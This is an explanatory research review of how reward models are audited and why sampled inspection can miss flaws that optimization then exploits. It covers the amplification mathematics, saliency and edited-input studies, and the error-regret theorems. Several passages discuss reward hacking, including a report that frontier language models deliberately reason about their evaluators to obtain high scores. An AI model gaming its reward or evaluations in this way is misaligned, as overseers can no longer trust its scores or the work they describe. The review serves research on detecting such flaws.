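# What inspecting a reward model on sampled inputs can and cannot reveal

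## How a reward model is checked, and where an optimizer takes it

A reward model is a learned function that gives a numerical score to an input, such as a prompt with a language model's response, or a single step taken by a robot. Developers use reward models when they can recognize the behaviour they want but cannot write it down as a rule. For example, most people can say which of two answers is more helpful, but nobody has a formula for helpfulness. A reward model turns many such judgements into a score that a computer can calculate millions of times. Developers then train or select another system, called the policy, so that its behaviour scores highly. The policy may be a chatbot, a game-playing program or a robot controller.

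A reward model's score is a proxy for the true reward, the score its designers would want it to give. The two can differ, so developers check a reward model before they rely on it, usually by looking at its scores on a sample of inputs. This takes little work and catches many errors. But optimization moves the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highest, and the sample may contain almost no such inputs.

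### Fitting scores to human comparisons

Reward models for language models are usually trained on comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that comparisons are practical because a rater may not know whether a response deserves a score of 7.3 or 8.1 but may still be confident about which of two responses is safer or more accurate. A reward model trained this way is also called a preference model.

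The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. In practice they minimize the average of −log P over those choices, which amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward. A pair that the model ranks correctly by a gap of 3 has a loss of 0.05, while a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same gap has a loss of 3.05.

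Only differences between responses to the same prompt enter the formula. Adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change the fit, so an inspector can learn very little from a raw score of 4 alone. For this reason, Zhao recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons (pairs kept back from training), its calibration, and its downstream results. The model extrapolates when it scores responses unlike those in its labelled pairs. If every rejected response in those pairs was obviously bad, for example, the model may learn coarse distinctions of format or refusal and nothing about subtle factual errors.

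The inspected inputs come from the audit distribution, which is often the same pool of prompts and responses that supplied the training comparisons. The policy-induced distribution is the distribution of inputs that the reward model receives from a given policy. The two may be similar at first, since developers commonly collect responses from the reference policy, meaning the policy before they optimize it against the reward model. Every training update then shifts the policy-induced distribution without changing the audit sample.

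### What optimization does to a rare flaw

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N. The system draws N responses from the reference policy, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy stays the same. Best-of-N can return a flawed response only if that response is among the N draws, so it can multiply the probability of any response by at most N.

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable, over many rounds. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output distribution departs from the reference policy's. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses that the policy produces, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give a response.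 The algorithm maximizes the average reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β penalizes departure from the reference policy more heavily.

This objective has an exact solution, which Zhao derives in a few lines. Require the probabilities to sum to one, set the derivative with respect to each π(y | x) to zero, and log(π/π_ref) comes out as r/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Hence

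π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses. The best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

The exponential is what makes rare flaws dangerous. Suppose that one kind of flawed response has a reference probability of one in a million, and that all other responses to the prompt earn the same reward. An audit of 10,000 samples from the reference policy has about a 1% chance of containing even one flawed response. Now suppose that the reward model overrates the flaw, so that it earns 20β more than everything else. Its weight becomes one millionth of exp(20), or about 485, against a weight of about 1 for all other responses together. After optimization the flaw makes up 485/486 of the policy's output, about 99.8%. The outcome depends steeply on the size of the error:

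| Excess reward of the flaw | Factor by which its odds grow | Share of output after optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 5β | 148 | 0.015% |
| 10β | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 13.8β | 1 million | about 50% |
| 15β | 3.3 million | 77% |
| 20β | 485 million | 99.8% |

The penalty fails to hold the policy back because it grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability. Putting nearly all of the output on a one-in-a-million response incurs a penalty of about 13.8β and gains about 20β in reward. The table also shows that the outcome depends heavily on β, which is not part of the reward model. A flaw worth 10β takes 2.2% of the output. If the developers halve β, the same flaw is worth 20 of the new units and takes 99.8%, although the reward model and its audit are unchanged. The mean score doesn't reveal the problem either, since a flaw worth 20β raises it by only 0.00002β under the reference policy.

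Best-of-N amplifies the flaw much less. With N = 64, the flaw appears in at most 64 of every million selected responses, and N would have to be near 700,000 for it to appear in half of them.

The formula describes the best possible policy under the objective, and a real training run may stop well short of it. Reinforcement learning algorithms work from samples, so a run can reinforce the flawed response only after sampling it, either by chance or after drifting toward it through intermediate responses that also score well. The example is best read as showing the direction in which optimization pushes the policy. Whether a particular reward model contains an error of that size, and whether training finds it, must be determined empirically, although theorems establish part of exactly how regret (the true reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy) depends on these factors.

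### What a clean sample bounds

An audit that finds no failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If a failure occurs with probability p, then n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after n samples with no failures, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who read of a complication rate of zero or had not yet had a disastrous complication themselves. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, give the example of a drug trial with 300 participants and no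 adverse effects, where the true rate might still be as high as 1 in 100.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. Finding no harmful outputs in 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, puts the harm rate below about 0.57%. Kaur, who works at the research laboratory of a security company, argues against dismissing such results, and for common faults this is right. If a fault occurs in 1% of cases, 299 prompts are enough to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Finding no harmful outputs in 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely when the true rate is 0.5% as when it is 1%, which is decent evidence for the lower rate. If both rates are ten times lower, the ratio falls to 1.3, and the result hardly distinguishes them.

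In the worked example, 10,000 clean samples would bound the flaw's rate at 3 in 10,000. The true rate is one in a million, 300 times lower, and establishing a bound that low would take three million clean samples. Either bound would hold only for the distribution that supplied the samples. Kaur lists as a separate condition that test inputs must represent the inputs met in deployment. With a reward model, optimization itself can break this condition. After training, the trained policy produces the flaw 99.8% of the time, even though the bound of 3 in 10,000 still holds for the reference policy.

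Developers can look for the flaw by sampling again from the trained policy, where one response would nearly always be enough to show it. But by then they have already spent the compute on the training run, and they still have to recognize the flaw when they see it.

### The argument from unfamiliar inputs

The example assumed an overrated response. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning*, which the AI safety researcher Erik Jenner published on April 12, 2022, gives a more general argument for expecting one. It appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on making AI systems do what people intend. The post starts from generous assumptions. Developers have a perfect reward signal, but it is too expensive to use at every step, for instance because it needs human feedback. They therefore train a reward model on it, in parallel with the policy, and the policy's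 only goal is a high score from that model.

Jenner argues that problems still arise because most possible inputs look nothing like the training data. A random function that fits the data will probably give some unfamiliar input a higher value than it gives any ordinary good input. Similarly, when researchers search for the image that a classifier scores as most dog-like, they get a strange texture that no one would call a photograph of a dog. A strong enough search over behaviour might also end at something unfamiliar, and Jenner expects most unfamiliar states of the world to be bad for people.

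Training the policy and the reward model in parallel helps with part of this, because people can label whatever new things the policy tries and correct the reward model. Jenner worries most about a policy that finds a high-scoring plan by reasoning about the world, without trying it first, so that the first attempt already does the damage. He assumes the policy can plan this way, and is less sure that the problem is fundamental if it can't. Later reports are relevant to this assumption. The online article *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic saw reward hacking (high scores by means the designers did not intend) in training runs, and that recent models often reason about how developers evaluate them and pursue a high score on purpose.

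Jenner also gives reasons the problem might not matter. Trained networks are not random functions, because their architecture and training method favour some ways of extending the data over others. More capable models may generalize well enough for the problem to disappear, but they would have to do so over the whole input space, not only near the training data. It might be enough for the reward model's highest scores to be close to things people want, even if the model is wrong in places. Developers could also penalize unfamiliar outcomes, which is easier than scoring them correctly, or use a KL penalty, though this could restrict the policy too much for it to be useful. Jenner's best guess was that the problem is serious, but Jenner would not have been shocked if it never mattered in practice.

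Reinforcement learning does not always find the flaws in a reward quickly. For EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers trained models on coding tasks with exploitable checks, varying the number of turns, the mix of exploits and the training settings. The models learned to exploit the checks very slowly or not at all unless the researchers prompted them to look for exploits. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. The checks were programs that tested code, not learned reward models, and the group's budget limited the size of the runs. The result is therefore better evidence of how readily moderate training finds a flaw than of how many flaws a reward model has.

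### Absent from the sample, or present and unnoticed

The flaws discussed so far never appear in the audit's sample, but an audit can also miss a flaw that appears many times if no one is looking for it. Loke and colleagues advise readers of drug trials that report "zero events" to ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, and how many patients the investigators followed and for how long. Investigators find substantially more adverse events when they actively monitor patients or use checklists than when they wait for patients to mention them.

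An audit of a reward model depends on the same two quantities: the probability p that a sampled input shows the flaw, and the probability d that an inspector who sees the flaw recognizes it. The chance that n samples produce at least one report is 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ. A flaw present in 1% of inputs will appear about 100 times in a sample of 10,000, but if inspectors recognize it once in a thousand encounters, the chance of any report is only about 10%. If such an audit produces no reports, the rule of three bounds the product pd but leaves p almost unconstrained.

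When the sample doesn't contain the flaw, an auditor can draw more samples, draw them from another distribution, or search directly for high-scoring inputs. When the flaw is in the sample but goes unnoticed, the auditor needs a better idea of what to look for, or a test that makes the flaw visible. Zhao describes a case in which more data of the same kind would not help. Annotators often prefer detailed answers because the short ones leave out important qualifications, and the reward model learns to use length as a predictor. Length is then a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with high reward in the data but isn't a reason for it. The audit sample contains many long answers, and the reward model ranks them as the annotators did, so held-out accuracy looks good. The policy can then raise its score by padding its answers, which becomes over-optimization if the score keeps rising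 while the answers get no better.

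## Gridworld and Atari rewards examined with saliency maps and edited inputs

To find a flaw that inspectors overlook, or that the sample cannot contain, an auditor has to work out what the reward model's output depends on. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) studied learned rewards for simple games using interpretability tools built to show what drives a neural network's output. As far as they knew, nobody had applied such tools to learned rewards before.

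They had two reasons for examining the reward rather than a policy trained on it. First, when a policy behaves badly, an observer often cannot tell whether the reward was wrong or the training failed. Second, a goal may be simpler than the means of reaching it. For example, a passenger in a strange city can predict that a friend's car will arrive at the airport without being able to predict any of the turns.

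The researchers trained networks to predict the true reward directly, using transitions (a state, an action and the state that follows) from a policy that already played well. This made the task easy for the reward model and avoided human judgements, which are noisy and often biased, so any errors the researchers found would not come from mistaken annotators.

### Gradients, blurs and edits

Gradient saliency measures how sensitive the reward is to each pixel of a single game screen. The researchers calculate the derivative of the reward with respect to each pixel's brightness and draw the results as a map. A large derivative means that a slight change to the pixel would change the reward a lot. The map covers only small changes to that one screen, so it can't show what would happen if a whole object vanished.

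An occlusion map uses larger changes to the input. The researchers blur one region of the screen, record how much the predicted reward changes, and repeat this across the image. Blurring hides an object's exact position and, when the input stacks several frames, its motion. The method suits games in which the important objects span many pixels.

The third tool is the counterfactual input, a screen that the researchers edit by hand and that the game might never produce. They used the two kinds of map to form guesses about the reward model, then tested those guesses with the edited screens. The edited screens take longer to make, and the researchers first need a guess worth testing.

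### The goal that disappears

A gridworld is a board of squares on which an agent moves. In this one, each observation was an 11-by-11 greyscale image, and one goal block appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the goal and 0 otherwise. The environment's code calculated the reward by finding the goal in the image before the move and checking whether the agent covered it in the image after the move.

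The saliency maps didn't fit this rule. The gradients were large for the image after the move and much smaller for the image before it, so the reward model seemed not to use the earlier image, which showed where the goal had been. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had instead learned to output 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 if none is. With a single goal, the two rules always agree, because the goal disappears from view exactly when the agent stands on it.

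Three edited transitions separated the rules:

| Transition | Intended reward | Reward model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, agent covers the only goal | 1 | about 1 |
| Unedited, agent elsewhere | 0 | about 0 |
| Goal deleted from the board | 0 | close to 1 |
| Second goal added, agent covers one of the two | 1 | close to 0 |
| Many goals added, agent covers one | 1 | negative |

The output in the last row was negative, so the researchers refined their guess. They proposed that visible goals lower the reward and that several of them push it below zero.

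No number of ordinary samples would have exposed this error. The original environment never shows zero goals before a move and never shows two, so a million transitions from it would have contained no visible error, and the rule of three would have given a very low failure rate. Ordinary samples were still useful because they produced the saliency maps that prompted the guess, but only an input from outside the sample could test it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, a 2019 paper on game-playing policies, had already recommended treating saliency maps as a source of falsifiable hypotheses, which researchers should check by intervening on the state of the game.

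### Why the wrong rule still trained a good policy

The researchers then built an environment with goals in both corners and used the old reward model in it. The model output about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative values when it hadn't, while the true rewards were 1 and 0. The second edit had produced the same kind of input, and the model's outputs there had looked like a plain failure. Yet policies trained on the learned reward earned almost exactly as much true reward as those trained on the true reward.

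This is possible because a policy depends on how rewards compare, and reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had worked out which changes to a reward are harmless in every environment. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is one. The other is potential shaping, which replaces R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

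Here s and s′ are the states before and after the action a, Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the value of a reward for every step of delay. Shaping does not change which policy is best because the extra terms almost all cancel over an episode. Step t contributes γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ), and the positive part of each step cancels the negative part of the next. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the starting state and not on the policy. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other transformation can make the best policy worse in some environment.

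The two-goal result fits this theory. Suppose, for example, that the output was 0 on a goal and −0.1 elsewhere. Adding 0.1 everywhere gives 0.1 on a goal and 0 elsewhere, which is the true reward divided by ten. Adding a constant is potential shaping with a constant Φ, at least when the agent can't change the length of an episode. If it could end the episode early, a small penalty on every step would give it a reason to do so.

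Michaud and colleagues also imagined an environment with an object that removed every goal once the agent touched it. Because of the wrong rule, the learned reward would be high once the goals were gone, so the policy that maximized it would head for the object and earn a true reward of 0. The same reward model trained a good policy in the two-goal environment.

An auditor therefore cannot judge how serious a flaw is by how much the reward model's output changes. Multiplying every reward by a thousand has no effect on behaviour, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may greatly change the policy even if the outputs barely differ. Ordinary saliency methods treat all changes in output alike. The researchers suggested building on measures of distance between reward functions that ignore transformations that don't affect behaviour.

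In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) simplified rewards before plotting them. They trained a function Φ to make the shaped reward as sparse or as smooth as possible. On a 10-by-10 gridworld, they disguised a simple reward (1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere) with several kinds of shaping, including a random one, and their method recovered something close to the original each time. Rewards learned from preference comparisons or demonstrations stayed noisy. Since shaping could not remove the noise, they concluded that it probably reflected real errors in what the models had learned. They also warned that shaping can make a reward easier or harder to optimize, so training on two rewards with the same best policy may still produce different results.

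### The ball and the score display

The second set of experiments used two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, with a true reward of 1 whenever the player scored a point. The input was four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of blocks, the occlusion maps showed that the reward depended mostly on the position of the ball. In Seaquest the most important region was the score display.

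Breakout also shows a score, but it changes one step after the reward arrives, too late to help predict it. Seaquest updates its score at once, so the reward model only had to detect that some pixels in the score display had changed, without recognizing the digits or anything about the game. Seaquest's score display is a spurious feature that predicts reward perfectly in the training data.

The researchers tested this by removing the display. The Breakout model's outputs stayed the same, while the Seaquest model's became much noisier. They then trained policies for 10 million steps with each reward, and measured the true return:

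| Game | Score display | Policy trained on true reward | Policy trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest | removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

With the learned reward, removing the display cut the return by 37% in Breakout, where the reward model's outputs had not changed, but by only 24% in Seaquest, where the occlusion maps gave reason to expect the larger drop. Policies trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, so part of the drop must have another cause, perhaps variation between runs. The table gives a single figure for each condition, which makes small differences hard to interpret. In every condition the learned reward produced well under two thirds of the return from the true reward, even in Breakout, where the map looked reassuring.

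Michaud and colleagues called their methods conservative because the methods flag many differences that don't matter along with the major ones. They also warned that the methods could give engineers a false sense of security, since they can miss real problems. The Breakout result supports this warning, as does the goal-destroying object, which nobody would think to test without already suspecting the rule behind it.

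Saliency can be more informative once a policy exists. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward for a robot arm that had to reach a target. The reward ranked 96.6% of held-out pairs correctly, but the resulting policy folded the arm and spun it. Two plots together explained the spinning. The first showed, using gradients, that the reward rose with the speed of one joint, and the second showed that this speed varied widely under the trained policy. The second plot needed data from the trained policy, which an auditor does not have before the policy is trained.

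### Editing sentences instead of pixels

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues later applied the same idea to reward models for language in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024). They started with a pair of responses that a reward model had ranked, then used a language model to make the preferred response worse, or the rejected one better, in 15 respects such as harmlessness, relevance and verbosity. If an edit reverses the ranking, the edited quality probably influenced the ranking.

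In one comparison that closely resembles the gridworld, two reward models with the same architecture but different training data both preferred a response that withheld private information about a phone number. The first model's ranking reversed when edits made this response less assertive or less appropriate in manner. The second model's ranking reversed only when edits made the response less sensitive or less informative. Both models would count as correct in a measure of held-out accuracy, though only the second seems to have taken privacy into account when ranking the pair. The edits also exposed a flaw in the second model, which gave a refusal to help with betting on dog fights a higher score when the refusal became disrespectful. Jiang and colleagues cannot guarantee that an edit that reverses the ranking exists or that their method will find it. They found one for both responses in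 69% and 80% of comparisons in two datasets of short answers, but in only 33% in a dataset of long answers.

A block can be deleted from a gridworld without changing anything else, but a language model asked to change one quality of a text usually changes others, which can mislead. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to change only the opening. In one example it also corrected the typing, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if starting with a vowel lowered it by two points. They correct for this by rewriting the text again to restore the vowel and comparing the two rewrites. Both rewrites had clean typing and scored −5.6, so the vowel had no effect. The correction works if the accidental changes are equally likely in both directions and add to the reward independently of the quality being tested.

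When Reber and colleagues applied this to leading reward models, the effect of length shrank so much that they thought "length bias" might be mainly an artefact of cruder measurements. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the same double rewriting and still found that models chose the wordier version in 60.1% of pairs. They also asked people to judge the pairs, so that they could distinguish strong preferences from mistaken ones. Reward models strongly preferred lists but disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, because people liked lists too. For vague answers and needless jargon, the disagreement exceeded 50%. Across the five features tested, models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. Fine-tuning on pairs in which the padded, vague or flattering version loses reduced this to 32.5%.

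All of these methods need someone to name the suspect quality in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to propose the explanation. It tests each proposal twice, by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its reward, and by removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its reward. The best explainer for each of three reward models passed both tests 41% to 48% of the time, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o and 19% to 23% for the method of Jiang and colleagues. The best explanations also let a judge predict the reward model's original choice about 92% of the time, so an explanation can predict choices well and still often fail when the responses are edited to test it.

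He and colleagues used just 50 response pairs to identify six suspicious patterns in one reward model's scoring, including higher scores for polished wording and for precise-sounding uncertainty. Fine-tuning the model against such patterns raised its score on a reward-hacking benchmark from 70.2 to 78.7. Fine-tuning on an equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so targeting the patterns accounts for less than a third of the gain.

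### Features inside the network

Other methods examine the reward model's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to a score. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites these activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a meaning a person can recognize. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, trained one with 16,384 features on a reward model for safety and picked out 32 that differed strongly between chosen and rejected responses. To test the selection, they reversed the labels of a small set of training pairs in which these features were most prominent and trained a new reward model. Its safety score dropped substantially, while its score on ordinary chat barely moved.

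Other projects build the decomposition into the score. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) places the autoencoder inside the reward model, and *IR³* (2026) uses one to turn a reconstructed reward into a list of feature contributions that an auditor can read. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) looks for neurons whose activations rise or fall with a spurious feature and cancels their influence on the score, but only for biases chosen beforehand.

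A readable list of contributions may still mislead. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared two measures of the importance of 64 internal components in each of two reward models. The first is the component's share of the final score, which is exactly the sum of all the shares. For the second, Nadaf replaced the component's activations with those from the other response in a pair and recorded how far the score moved. The two rankings had an average correlation of −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, so a large share did not indicate a large effect. For one pair, the last layers had the largest shares, but replacing activations in the first layer had the largest effect.

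These figures come from one pair per category, and a large effect in the first layer is unsurprising because everything later depends on it. They are still enough to show that a component's share of the score is poor evidence of what would happen if that component changed. Nadaf also proposes an experiment to connect such measurements to policies. Researchers would deliberately leave one quality out of a reward model's evaluation, use the library's diagnostics to predict which quality a policy will sacrifice, and then train the policy to test the prediction.

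## When low test error still permits a bad policy

None of these diagnostics guarantees anything about the policy a developer then trains, and low error on held-out data often doesn't either. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved that a sufficiently low error always ensures low regret, but that for any error level fixed in advance, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. They call it an error-regret mismatch when a reward model has low error on its data but the best policy according to that model has high regret.

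### Safe data distributions

Lukas Fluri explains the definitions and theorems in a summary on the discussion site LessWrong. Let R be the true reward, R̂ the reward model and D the data distribution. The error of R̂ is the average of |R̂ − R| over D, divided by the range of R (its highest value minus its lowest). An error of 0.01 means the scores are off by 1% of that range on average. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

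For a chosen error bound ε and regret bound L, the distribution D is safe if, for every reward model with an error of at most ε on D, every optimal policy has regret below L. A single counterexample makes D unsafe, even if no real training process would produce it. The definition uses the exact average error over D, not an estimate from samples, so an auditor cannot make an unsafe distribution safe by drawing more samples from it.

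The positive theorem covers any distribution that gives every input some probability. For each such D and each L, some ε is small enough to make D safe. As the permitted error shrinks toward zero, R̂ has to approach R on every input, until the two rewards share their best policies. Fluri and his co-authors also found how small is small enough. D is safe if

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × min D × L

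where J is a policy's expected total of discounted true reward, γ is the discount factor, and min D is the probability of the rarest input. They showed that this bound is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

When a language model gives one response to one prompt, a policy's return is the reward of its response, and everything before min D reduces to 1/√2. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million and the developer wants regret below 0.1, the error must be below 0.71 × 0.000001 × 0.1, or about 7 in 100 million.

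The number comes from the errors on two responses. Suppose that R̂ ranks a bad response at least as high as the best one, although the bad response's true reward is lower by 0.1 of the range. Then R̂ overrates the bad response, underrates the best one, or both, and the two errors add up to at least 0.1. Each error has a weight of at least one in a million in the average, so the average error is at least 1 in 10 million. Any smaller average error rules out this mistake. The general formula's threshold is lower by a factor of √2.

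No developer could confirm an error that low by sampling. Even if every sampled score were exactly right and no single error could exceed the range of R, by the rule of three, they would need about 42 million samples. The problem is far worse for real language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word pieces a model writes one at a time), there are more than 10⁴⁶⁹ responses of 100 tokens, so at least one has a probability below 10⁻⁴⁶⁹.

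### Hiding a bad policy in rare inputs

In practice, developers settle for an error they can reach and measure. The negative results start from there, with ε and L fixed. Suppose that some policy has a regret of at least L, and that all the inputs it visits have a combined probability below ε under D. Then D is unsafe. The proof constructs a reward model that passes the test and still leads to the bad policy:

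1. Let R̂ equal the true reward on every input that the bad policy never visits.
2. On the inputs that it does visit, set R̂ to the highest value that the true reward takes anywhere.
3. The bad policy now earns the highest possible score at every step, so it is optimal for R̂.
4. The error is zero on most inputs and at most the full range on the rest. Its average is therefore no larger than the probability of the rest, which is below ε.

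In the one-prompt example, the reward model can give the top score to a bad response that has a probability of one in a million. This adds at most 0.000001 to the average error, which is 10,000 times smaller than a tolerance of 0.01.

Collecting data on the neglected inputs does not always solve the problem. Take ε = 0.01 and suppose there are 100 policies that each have a regret of at least L and share no inputs with one another. The probabilities of their 100 sets of inputs add up to at most 1, so however the developers distribute the data, at least one set has a probability of 0.01 or less, and the construction works there. The same argument works for any ε once there are at least 1/ε such policies.

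A distribution D that is unsafe at one error tolerance ε can be safe at a smaller one. Suppose one prompt has a single good response with a reward of 1 and 100 bad ones with a reward of 0, and D gives all 101 the same probability, about 0.0099. Making a bad response optimal then adds at least 0.0099 to the average error, so D is safe for ε = 0.005. With a million bad responses, ε would have to be below one in a million. The required accuracy therefore depends on the number of possible bad responses, which is very large for a language model.

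Lukas Fluri and his co-authors illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as in different languages or with a cat emoji in place of every space. At least one style will be very rare in the training data, so a reward model can overrate harmful answers in that style with almost no increase in error. The argument relies on a large set of bad policies, and the example provides one for each style. Fluri considers this situation not that uncommon. The example shows that a reward model could have this flaw, but a model would have it in practice only if it recognized harm in all the common styles and missed it in the rare one.

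For optimization without a penalty, the paper also shows that D is safe exactly when its probabilities satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Calculating these inequalities requires knowing the true reward and how the environment works, so the test is usable only in toy problems.

### With a KL penalty

The first theorem has a counterpart for optimization with a KL penalty. If D gives every input a nonzero probability, and the reference policy does not already maximize the true reward minus the penalty, then a small enough error guarantees that the optimized policy has less regret than the reference policy, though possibly only slightly less.

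The negative result also survives. It assumes the standard procedure, in which the reference policy supplies the responses that people compare. It has two conditions:

- The reference policy gives every response some probability.
- For every prompt, at least one response has a low true reward and a sufficiently small probability under the reference policy.

Under these conditions, the comparison data are unsafe whatever mix of prompts the developers choose. A reward model can predict people's choices to within ε on average, but the policy that maximizes its score minus the penalty can still have a regret of at least L. Lukas Fluri expects the conditions to hold for real language models, which concentrate their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses.

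The penalty doesn't remove the problem because, as in the earlier worked example, a one-in-a-million flaw appears in about 99.8% of the policy's outputs once flawed responses score 20β higher than all others. Overrating them by that much barely changes the average error. Suppose the true reward is 0 for flawed responses and 1 for all others. With β = 0.1, the reward model has to give flawed responses a score of 3, which adds 0.000003 to the average error. With a penalty 100 times heavier, the score would have to be 201, which would still add only about 0.0002.

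A score of 201 on a scale of 0 to 1 is an extreme error, so the danger depends partly on how often reward models make such errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the error is light-tailed, meaning roughly that extreme errors are exponentially rare, the optimal policy can reach an arbitrarily high true reward as the developers relax the KL penalty. If extreme errors are more common than that, the error is heavy-tailed, and some policies obtain an arbitrarily high score with no more true reward than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues measured reward models and found results consistent with light tails, but they warned that future reward models might have heavy-tailed errors, which are common in other fields.

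### EPIC and its coverage distribution

If a low error is informative only about inputs that the data cover, a measure of reward quality should specify those inputs. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed such a measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It compares two rewards without training a policy and is unaffected by the harmless transformations that Ng and colleagues identified.

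To calculate it, an auditor first cancels any potential shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S and S′ are randomly drawn states, A is a randomly drawn action, and E denotes the average over these draws. If shaping has lowered R(s, a, s′) by Φ(s), it has lowered the average of R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels it. The other terms cancel Φ(s′) and any constant in the same way.

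The auditor then draws transitions from a chosen coverage distribution and calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that agree up to scale and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the loss from optimizing the wrong reward. Measured in units of true reward, the regret is at most

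16 × K × ‖R‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared true rewards. K measures how far the policies leave the coverage distribution. It is the smallest number for which K times a transition's probability under that distribution is at least its probability under either optimal policy, at every time step. If the optimal policy for the learned reward makes a transition half the time, and the coverage distribution includes it once in a million draws, K is at least 500,000. If the coverage distribution never includes it, no finite K exists and the theorem gives no bound.

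Broad coverage keeps K finite but can make it large. On a board of 100 squares with four moves, there are 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 combinations of square, move and next square. A uniform distribution over them ensures only that K is at most 40,000. But if each move from a given square always leads to the same next square, only 400 combinations can occur, and a uniform distribution over those lowers the limit to 400. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend covering all plausible transitions and leaving out impossible ones. The ideal distribution would resemble the transitions that the two optimal policies produce, but finding these policies requires the training that EPIC was meant to avoid.

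They tested the method in a simulated maze where an agent must move around a wall to reach a goal. Most of the rewards came from standard learning methods. They designed one reward, Mirage, to fool the comparison. It equalled the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, which paid more than the goal. They drew transitions from an agent moving at random, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two:

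| Reward | Distance from true reward, random agent | Expert | Mixture | True return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.19 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Learned from demonstrations (state only) | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

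Mirage was indistinguishable from the true reward when tested on the expert's transitions. It looked better than any learned reward on the random agent's transitions, yet the policy trained on it was the worst in the table. A mixture of the two revealed the problem because the expert's moves took the agent around the wall and the random moves then took it off the expert's path. Gleave and colleagues concluded that any black-box test "only has predictive power on transitions visited during testing".

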